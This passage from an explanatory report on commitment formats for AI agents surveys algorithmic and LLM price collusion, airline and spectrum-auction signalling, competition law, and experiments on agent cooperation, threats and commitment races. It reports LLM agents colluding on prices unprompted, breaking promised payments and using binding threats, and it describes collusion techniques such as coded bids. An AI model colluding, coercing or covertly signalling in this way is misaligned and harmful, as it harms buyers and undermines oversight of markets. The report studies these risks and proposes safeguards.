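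One seller's promise can be enough to raise prices. If B publicly binds itself to charge whatever D charges, D can no longer win customers by cutting its price. Each earns 50 times the price D picks, so D picks 10, although it has promised nothing. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) points out that ordinary pricing software already commits a company in this way, because the software changes prices much more often than anyone changes its instructions.

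### Algorithms that rivals can decode

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models companies that commit to pricing algorithms for a while. Over time, each can learn the other's algorithm and revise its own. The paper concludes that, under certain conditions, the companies' joint profits in every equilibrium are close to a monopolist's in the long run.

For example, suppose two sellers, B and D, each earn 2 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If D's algorithm always charges the low price, B earns 1 whether its own algorithm does the same or copies D's price, so B loses nothing by copying. When D next revises its algorithm, it decodes B's and finds that it can earn 2 by charging the high price or 1 by charging the low one. D therefore raises its price, B's algorithm matches it,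 and both earn 2.

Salcedo's result holds only if sellers rarely revise their algorithms. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, confirm the result under that condition but consider the condition unrealistic. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, even a mild version of his assumption means that sellers revise their algorithms about once every 20 years. If they revise them five times a year, many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices.

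Lamba and Zhuk get a firmer result by assuming that each seller responds only to its rival's current algorithm. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly a monopolist's profit or more. High prices are therefore likely in these models, but not inevitable.

Salcedo's companies need time to decode one another. Agents that publish signed, machine-readable commitments could do so immediately, and each could be sure that the other would keep its commitments.

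### Messages in airline fares

Airlines have used a shared format to negotiate prices. In the late 1980s, nearly every American airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the big airlines owned. ATP passed them on to travel agents' reservation systems and to the other airlines. An airline could attach footnotes to a fare, each with a short code. A footnote might give a first ticket date, when the fare was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end, but neither date bound the airline.

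The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) describes how eight airlines allegedly bargained through these fields. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a future first ticket date. Others accepted by filing the same fares and date, or countered with different fares. If an airline held out, the airlines postponed the date. They lost no sales in the meantime, because customers couldn't yet buy the new fares. The footnote codes showed which fares belonged to the same deal.

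In April 1989, American Airlines offered a discount on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all its flights on that route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only days away. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same code and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. For many travellers, a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

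The government identified more than fifty such agreements. Its expert estimated that one of them cost travellers at least 11 million dollars in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without a trial or admitting anything.

Ticket dates could in principle warn customers about price changes, but they were wrong 54 per cent of the time, and travel agents could not see the footnote codes. The settlement therefore banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales that an airline had advertised to the public. It also banned codes that served only to link fares, such as empty footnotes. ATP could no longer send fare changes to airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems.

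These remedies achieved little. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement, and she concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect".

At least one airline allegedly used another field, travel dates, which the settlement had not restricted because passengers need to know when a fare is valid. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published a fare with stricter conditions that applied only to travel from a future date. That let it propose the stricter conditions with little risk of losing passengers. American paid $3 million to settle the claim.

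### Codes in the last digits of a bid

Bidders in the US government's radio spectrum auctions signalled to one another through their bids. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) simultaneously auctioned 1,479 licences across 493 numbered markets. Bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, and everyone could see who had bid what.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between US West and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod was also the highest bidder in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000, until US West bid $313,378 there. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to win Waterloo back, but it kept bidding for Rochester. US West then bid $62,378 for a licence McLeod held in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up Rochester. Both US West bids ended in Rochester's market number,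 and choosing those three digits cost US West at most $999 per bid.

Six of the 153 bidders regularly sent such signals, with or without the digits, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum. On the licences open to large companies, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of that gap is due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. Without Sprint, the other bidders paid $3.58.

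Cramton and Schwartz found little direct loss on the licences that bidders won by signalling, at most about 23 million dollars in an auction that raised over 2 billion. They suspect the threat of retaliation did more damage by discouraging rivals from bidding on other licences. This is plausible but hard to prove, and they acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial.

The Justice Department sued three bidders, Mercury PCS, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, for using coded bids to reach agreements with rivals (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*). The companies settled by promising not to use trailing numbers again, and paid no penalty. The FCC's new software had already made such numbers impossible, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*.

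The new software made bidders choose from a menu of amounts. Bidders had been able to send any of 1,000 messages through three digits they chose freely, and the menu reduced that number, usually to nine. The menu also helped honest bidders, some of whom had accidentally bid ten times what they intended by typing an extra zero.

Bidders could still retaliate. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaiian licence that T-Mobile was winning in the 2006 auction. T-Mobile immediately bid on a Missouri licence that Cavalier was winning. It was T-Mobile's only bid there. Cavalier took back the Missouri licence and never bid on Hawaii again.

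In a 2008 auction, the FCC hid bidders' identities until the bidding was over, so that bidders couldn't tell which rivals to punish. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and found signs that the rule changes had limited tacit collusion, which is coordination without an explicit agreement. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the licences and the industry also changed between auctions. MetroPCS objected that small bidders need to know who else is bidding so they can reassure their lenders about what a licence is worth.

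The FCC probably did better than the airline settlement because it could redesign the whole auction. After the settlement, the airlines still set fares every day against the same rivals, whose names they could see.

### Experiments with AI sellers

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price even when they cannot send each other messages. Each program tried out prices and tracked which were profitable. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) sums up two objections to this work: that such programs need very long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them.

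In 2024, Sara Fish and two colleagues showed that language models don't need that training. Their agents set prices over 300 rounds. They were told to seek long-run profit and could see past prices and their own notes. Nobody told them to collude and they couldn't communicate with each other, but their prices rose above the competitive level. Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how far prices rose.

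Many of these experiments pair an agent with a near copy of itself, which may exaggerate the risk of collusion. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), older kinds of learning algorithm competed for 250,000 rounds. When algorithms of the same type competed, only one type produced high prices, and mixed pairs rarely did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) questions the language-model studies because real companies' agents will differ from one another and real markets are messier.

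A shared commitment format would weaken that objection, because two quite different models could submit the same two lines and charge 10 without either learning how the other behaves.

#### Letting the sellers talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared sellers that could exchange messages with sellers that could not, over 30 rounds of a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers that could talk tried to coordinate much more often. They asked for more than the competitive price throughout, and their prices became more alike. Without messages, prices were no longer above the competitive level after the tenth round. But the sellers that could talk made less profit than the others over the 30 rounds, and they turned more of their high prices into profit only towards the end.

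*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines whether anyone punishes cheats. In one part, two agents trading an asset could send each other up to 30 words per round, in 40 sessions of 200 rounds. A cartel would have kept its orders small. In a sample of 300 messages from one of the models, 71 per cent referred to acting together, but 44 per cent proposed trading more and only 25 per cent proposed trading less. None of the messages threatened a rival that traded more than agreed. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones might behave differently.

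The rival sellers in these experiments could talk, but they couldn't make binding promises that depended on each other, which a commitment format would let them do. The work of Duclaux and colleagues on programs that read one another comes closest to testing this. In their experiments, the programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about one another. Duclaux and colleagues treat that cooperation as a model of collusion because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to keep one another in check.

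Enforcement can also work against a cartel. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that agents colluded less when they stood to lose a deposit if caught. It also reports that, in markets where companies choose how much to produce, telling agents not to collude was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that companies run by language models had earlier divided the products in such markets among themselves without exchanging any messages.

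### Which features of a format matter

**Public commitments.** The two-line cartel works only if B and D can read each other's commitments. If only the customer can see B's promise, D can safely undercut it. Sharma's PACT draft hides bids until bidding closes and then reveals them, so a cartel could see who had cheated. Revealing only the winning price would make cheating harder to detect, but it would also make it harder for losing bidders to check that they had lost fairly and for buyers to learn the going rate.

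PACT's rule of paying the winner the second-lowest bid has a similar drawback. In the image job, B's cost was 380 euros and its closest rival's was 400, so B received 400. If the rival agreed to bid A's maximum of 450, B would receive 450 and could share the extra 50. The rival couldn't gain by cheating, because it would have to bid below 380 to win and would then receive only 380, which is less than its cost. If winners received their own bids, B would have to bid close to 450 to gain as much from the deal, and the rival could win the job by bidding 440, for a profit of 40. But honest sellers would then have to guess what others were bidding instead of bidding their costs.

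A format could prohibit any promise that depends on another seller's price or promise. None of the four formats compared earlier has a field for such a condition, though anyone could publish an A2A extension that adds one. A ban would also rule out some harmless promises, such as an offer by B to deliver on Friday only if another company finishes its part on Wednesday. Software may not be able to tell a partner from a competitor.

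A ban would not stop all collusion either. B's pricing software could copy D's price even if B's commitments never mentioned D. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that learning algorithms can keep prices high without looking at the rival's actions, because each algorithm punishes itself for cutting its price.

People collude more easily when they can exchange free text. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard announcements helped sellers collude only when there were two of them, while free-form messages also helped larger groups. But A and B need free text to discuss an unusual job, so a sensible compromise would be to allow it between a buyer and a seller and forbid it between competing sellers.

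Agents can also send messages through numbers, as US West did with its bids. If prices had to be multiples of 10 euros, B could no longer hide a code in the last digit. Rounding would change the price of a 400-euro job by less than 10 euros, or 2.5 per cent.

Announcing prices in advance lets sellers propose them to one another without losing customers, but forbidding such announcements can hurt buyers. In an opinion piece for the Foundation for Economic Education, a traveller complained that he had bought his ticket too early because airlines could no longer warn travel agents about coming fare cuts.

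Making advance price announcements binding seems better than forbidding them. In 2016, the European Commission accepted such an arrangement from 14 container shipping companies that had been announcing price increases weeks ahead. The companies agreed to announce prices at most 31 days before they took effect and to treat the announced prices as maximums. A commitment format could likewise require every announced price to be a promise to customers. A seller could then no longer announce a price just to see how its rivals reacted, though it would lose some freedom to respond if its costs rose.

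The economist Joseph Harrington argues that competition law had to rely on indirect evidence because nobody could observe a manager's thinking, whereas an investigator can read a pricing algorithm. He proposes banning algorithms that support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. Signed commitments would be even easier to examine, since a two-line rule is simpler to interpret than a language model's weights.

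Such logs would contain companies' costs, customers and plans, and a leak could help the cartels the logs were meant to expose. A log that everyone could read immediately would also show each seller what its rivals had just done. Giving authorities immediate access and publishing only summaries, after a delay, would be safer.

### Agreements between agents in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Companies that merely watch and match each other's prices do not break it. The two-line cartel should be easy to classify as an agreement, because B in effect makes an offer with its commitment and D accepts by making an identical one. The Justice Department treated the airlines' matching fare filings as agreements in much the same way.

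It would be harder to condemn B for promising to match D's price, or D for responding with a price of 10. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) think that this kind of collusion falls outside standard competition law because the sellers never communicate directly.

Some lawyers want courts to go further. Fisher (2026) argues in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* that the law treats tacit collusion as unlikely, an assumption that algorithms have made outdated. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that tacit collusion by algorithms already counts as an agreement. Courts have worried that they could stop tacit collusion only by setting prices themselves, but Sethi replies that they could order companies to avoid certain algorithms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that agents should be certified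 before they make market decisions.

The main argument against such proposals is that the evidence comes mostly from simple laboratory markets, and a broad rule could restrict software that just keeps up with competitors. This is a good reason to be careful about regulating pricing software in general, but a weaker one when a company publishes a binding promise to match its rivals, because the company has chosen to tell them how it will respond.

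Intent is also hard to establish, which matters most in criminal cases, where prosecutors have to prove it. If B's company told its agent only to maximise profit, the company may not have known that the agent joined a cartel, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can ascribe intent to the agent in the traditional sense.

### Agreements between agents in EU law

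European law also forbids "concerted practices", a term that covers coordination short of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee working under the company's direction, so a company can't escape liability by blaming its software.

The closest precedent is *Eturas*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message through the system about capping online discounts at 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the cap. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting or reporting it. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

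An agent normally processes every message it receives, so B's company might struggle to argue that a proposal went unread. No court has settled whether a company is treated as knowing what its agent reads. B's company would be safer if its agent rejected proposals from competitors and reported them to a person.

### When the format's provider is liable

The Justice Department sued ATP as well as the airlines. It claimed that running the fare system in that form was itself an illegal agreement, separate from any price-fixing. Because the system also had legitimate uses, judging this claim meant weighing the system's harm against its benefits, and the department stressed that the ticket dates and codes did little for consumers.

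More recent American cases concern pricing software that competitors share. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same software. That November, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department. The settlement limits how the software may use competing landlords' private data and requires that data used to train its models be at least a year old. Since January 2026, California has expressly banned using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy.

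In Europe, a provider can be liable even if it sells nothing in the affected market. In 2015, the Court of Justice upheld fines against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for chemical cartels and knew the meetings' purpose.

A body that publishes a general-purpose format like A2A is in a much safer position than AC-Treuhand because it doesn't know what each pair of agents will promise. Its position would be worse if competing sellers asked it for a field that made their prices depend on one another, and it added the field without being able to explain how buyers would benefit.

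## How a format can support cooperation or threats

Agents will make most of their agreements with customers and suppliers rather than competitors. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much binding agreements help language models cooperate.

### Promises compared with contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models play a board game. Each player moves across a small board of mostly red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's chips. A player scores nothing unless it reaches the far corner, which earns it 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

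The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to pay. Across six models, players failed to pay 32 per cent of the time, with rates from 1 per cent for Haiku-4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been innocent, since a player could run out of chips.

In other games, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. A coded contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and software moved the chips. A player that could not pay scored zero. With a natural-language contract, a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games with promises only, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language contract.

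The natural-language contract did worse than no contract. Its terms were as generous as the coded contract's, with both covering about 1.3 of the 2 squares each player needed. But players with a coded contract proposed 3.0 further deals per game to fill the gap, while those with a natural-language contract proposed only 1.4. When they rejected a deal, they nearly always cited the existing contract. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it settled everything.

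Whether a contract divided squares or points also affected who got the better deal, even with the same models and boards. On boards where one player could finish alone, contracts over squares gave both players the same number of squares about half the time, and they raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent. When the players negotiated over points instead, in 39 per cent of cases only one of them stood to receive any. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and all six are well behind today's best models.

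In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games that reward selfishness. They told each model to maximise its own points and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the group achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with nothing added | 7% |
| New partners each round, with access to their records | 23–32% |
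| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| A binding contract | 80% |

Each agent proposed a contract, and the group voted on the proposals. The contracts set payments that depended on what each player did. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2 changes that last outcome to 1 for the defector and 2 for the other, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

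The gains varied widely between models. GPT-4o got 45 per cent of what full cooperation would have given it, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 per cent, so Gemini must have gained at the others' expense. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, most models wrote contracts that made cooperation stable only half to two-thirds of the time.

Agents in the 7 per cent baseline could not talk to one another, so the experiment by Wyse and colleagues is the better comparison with mere promises. Neither experiment tested escrow, though scoring zero for a missed payment works much like losing a large deposit.

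### Agents that can forget

A might want to inspect B's labels before paying for them, but once A has seen them, it no longer needs to pay. Schlegel and Sun suggest that an agent running in secure hardware could inspect the goods and then either buy them or provably forget them. B would use attestation to check in advance that the hardware will delete the labels if A declines.

Provably forgetting information can also take the place of a promise not to use it. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the most the customer would pay each day is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.30 on the first day, then 0.60 on the second if the customer bought and 0.30 if not. Customers who foresee this buy on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.60 to them. The shop earns 0.90 from 40 per cent of customers and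 0.30 from another 30 per cent, an average of 0.45 per customer. If it provably forgets who bought, it charges 0.50 on both days and earns an average of 0.50.

The shop's gain comes from its customers, whose average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks 10,000 dollars and a buyer offers 4,000. The buyer keeps erasing its memory of the haggling, so the seller cannot wear it down by holding out, and gives in. These results are theoretical, but they show how a device that makes trade possible can also help an agent refuse to compromise.

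### Threats and the race to commit

Suppose B has finished the labels by Thursday and it is too late for A to hire anyone else. The labels are worth 500 euros to A's company, which has agreed to pay 400. B threatens to delete them unless A adds 90 euros. A can ignore the threat, because B's company would lose the 400 euros if B deleted the labels.

If B can bind itself to delete the labels unless A pays more, and A can check that it has done so, the threat becomes believable. A is better off paying 490 euros for labels worth 500 than taking a refund and having no labels, so B gains 90 euros without deleting anything. But B would have had no reason to make the threat if it knew that A had already bound itself never to raise the price, so each side gains by binding itself first.

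Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that racing to commit first could lead agents into disaster. Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 10 units. Each names a demand, and both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 10 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. If B commits to demanding 7 and A finds out, A's best demand is 3. If both commit to 7 before learning of the other's commitment, the demands add up to 14 and both get nothing.

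Committing blindly can still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose an agent that waits gets 3 if the other has committed to 7, and 5 if the other has waited too. If the other commits with probability r, an agent can expect

- from committing: 7(1 − r)
- from waiting: 3r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 2r

Committing is better than waiting whenever r is below 0.4. If both agents commit with probability 0.4, neither gains by changing its plan, and both get nothing 16 per cent of the time. Each gets 4.2 on average, compared with 5 if both had waited.

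Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to avoid this problem, because they gain by committing before others do and so may commit before they have thought the matter through. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats by arguing that software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, just by changing its code, and that a bad reputation may deter it less. He isn't certain that the problem will be serious. For a 400-euro job, courts and repeat business should usually prevent it. The danger is greater when the stakes are high and the parties don't expect to meet again.

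### Ways out of the race

An agent can make its demand depend on the other's, for example by asking for 5 from anyone who does the same. It still has to decide how to treat an agent that has committed to 7. If it always gives in, other agents benefit from demanding 7, but if it never gives in, both get nothing.

It could instead give in 70 per cent of the time. The other agent then expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it would get by being fair, and the agent that gives in gets 2.1 on average instead of nothing. This also makes honest disagreements about fairness less damaging. If A thinks 6–4 is fair and B insists on 5–5, A could accept slightly less than four times in five instead of never. The format must provide a random draw that neither side can rig and let B read A's rule before B commits.

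Another remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments bind. For example, both agents might post commitments on Monday that don't bind until Wednesday. If both have posted 7, they can see the clash and withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the delay may only postpone the race until Wednesday. It helps if an agent can file a withdrawal that takes effect only if the other withdraws too.

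### Making a clash less costly

The two agents could agree on 5 each in advance, but if each expects to get 7, neither will regard 5 as a gain. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes the same point about players choosing between a game of Chicken and a certain 5 dollars each. Which option is better depends on how they would play Chicken.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around this in 2022, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would have played the original. For example, suppose each agent can demand only 7 or 3:

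| | B demands 7 | B demands 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 7** | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **A demands 3** | 3, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each demands 7 with probability 4/7. They clash about 33 per cent of the time, and each gets 3 on average. If their owners agree that a clash will give each side 2 instead of nothing, clashing becomes less harmful, so each agent demands 7 with probability 0.8 and they clash 64 per cent of the time. Each still gets only 3 on average.

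Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is for both owners also to instruct their agents to choose as though a clash still gave them nothing. The agents then clash as often as before, but each clash costs less, and the average rises to about 3.65. Written as a clause, it might read:

```
active:       only if A's and B's companies have both signed this clause
moves:        each agent sends a hash of "7" or "3", then reveals it
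7 and 7:      2 units each
otherwise:    as demanded
instruction:  both agents treat "7 and 7" as worth 0
```

Without the first line, a company that signed alone would bind its agent to the clause and get no promise in return. The last line is the hardest to check because attestation cannot show that a language model will follow an instruction.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid that line by changing all the payoffs in proportion. Their example is a version of Chicken:

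| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the changed game is half the original plus 2.5, so each player's options compare exactly as before. The extra value comes from an outcome the players would never reach by themselves, in which the second player concedes and the first gets 8 while the second gets nothing. In the changed game, the players only name their moves. If the first names "dare" and the second names "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both name "dare", a lottery makes them clash 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

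This version needs payments that depend on the named moves, and some value that the original game leaves unused. In the game with demands of 7 and 3, the outcomes 7–3 and 3–7 already use all 10 units, so neither side can gain there without the other losing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling an insurance-like contract to an outsider overcomes this limit in nearly every game where the total isn't fixed.

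All these schemes assume that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption. Language models may not behave this way, since harmless-looking phrases changed how they set prices.

#### When each side has a reason to take part

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that read each other and renegotiate after a clash. Each program first works out what it would have done without renegotiating. The programs replace the result only if it is wasteful, and they choose one that is better for both.

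They found that, under mild conditions on its beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Roughly, the player must not expect its willingness to renegotiate to make the other side tougher. Each player also prefers to accept, at a minimum, every renegotiated outcome that gives it the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient deal, meaning one that wastes nothing.

When the only demands are 7 and 3, the efficient deals are 7–3 and 3–7, so the lowest payoff a player can get from an efficient deal is 3. The guarantee would then give two agents that both demanded 7 at least 3 each instead of nothing. If agents could demand anything from 0 to 10, an efficient deal could leave one player with nothing, so the guarantee would be worthless. A format that limits how much either side can demand could therefore protect both sides better than one that leaves demands open.

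### What to build into a format

Promises and threats are both commitments to do something on a condition, so a format cannot allow one and forbid the other by its wording alone. A useful test is who can cancel the commitment. If B threatens A by committing to delete the labels, A, as the creditor, can release B and end the threat. A would not release B from a promise to deliver. B could get around this by naming a friendly third party as the creditor, so a format should also require consent from anyone the commitment would harm.

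Requiring consent doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation, because Wyse and colleagues' contracts also needed both sides' agreement. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when one side can make them without the other's acceptance.

Reid and colleagues sort controls into those the company running an agent can apply, those applied through rules that several companies agree on, and those applied through the infrastructure their agents share. Most of the choices below appear in their report, but expiry dates for commitments do not.

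| Design choice | How it helps | What it costs | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional clauses | Agents can back down together | Cartels can use them too | Operator of the shared infrastructure |
| Expiry | A deadlock ends by itself | Long jobs need renewals | The two companies, in their contract |
| Limits on stakes | There is less to threaten | Large jobs need several contracts | Each company, for its own agent |
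| Cancellation windows | Someone can stop a mistake | The other side has to wait | Marketplace rules and infrastructure |
| Selective disclosure | A threatener knows less about its target | Proofs are harder to build | Operator of the shared infrastructure |
| Persistent identity | Bad conduct has consequences later | Less privacy, and a harder start for newcomers | Operator of the shared infrastructure |

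Limits on stakes are the easiest to adopt, because A's company needs nobody's permission. If B delivered four batches of 2,500 images for 100 euros per batch, it could threaten only the current batch. That batch is worth 125 euros to A's company, so B could demand at most 25 euros extra, and A could take the remaining batches elsewhere.

Cancellation windows need more care. They let A wait for B to reconsider a threat, but they also let B withdraw a promise and take the 550-euro job. The window should therefore close before the work starts. Reid and colleagues describe a manager who lowers a purchasing agent's limit from 20,000 to 10,000 dollars during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A short clearance period would let the company stop the purchase, but only if someone notices the error in time, and agents can make deals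 much faster than people can review them.

No organisation can impose any of this on every agent on the open internet. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but there is no comparable issuer for agents that people run on their own computers. Without lasting identities, an agent that has carried out a threat can return under a new name. It can also pose as many agents that praise one another, which Reid and colleagues call a Sybil attack.

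Tying every agent to a verified person or company would make this much harder. But the checks tend to rely on identity documents, phone numbers or payment cards, and a permanent identifier lets trading partners combine their records of everything an agent buys. Hiding the details of each deal helps only partly. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can reveal a secret through the pattern of what it refuses and concedes, even if each message is harmless on its own.

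Ratings put newcomers at a disadvantage, because agents with good ratings attract more work, which brings them more ratings, whether or not they are better. A new labelling company might have to offer a 400-euro deposit per job where B offers 160, so with ten jobs under way it would have 4,000 euros tied up, compared with B's 1,600. Ratings may not yet be useful enough to justify this disadvantage, since the models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Selective disclosure could make entry cheaper by letting a newcomer prove that it has enough money to cover a refund without showing anyone its accounts.
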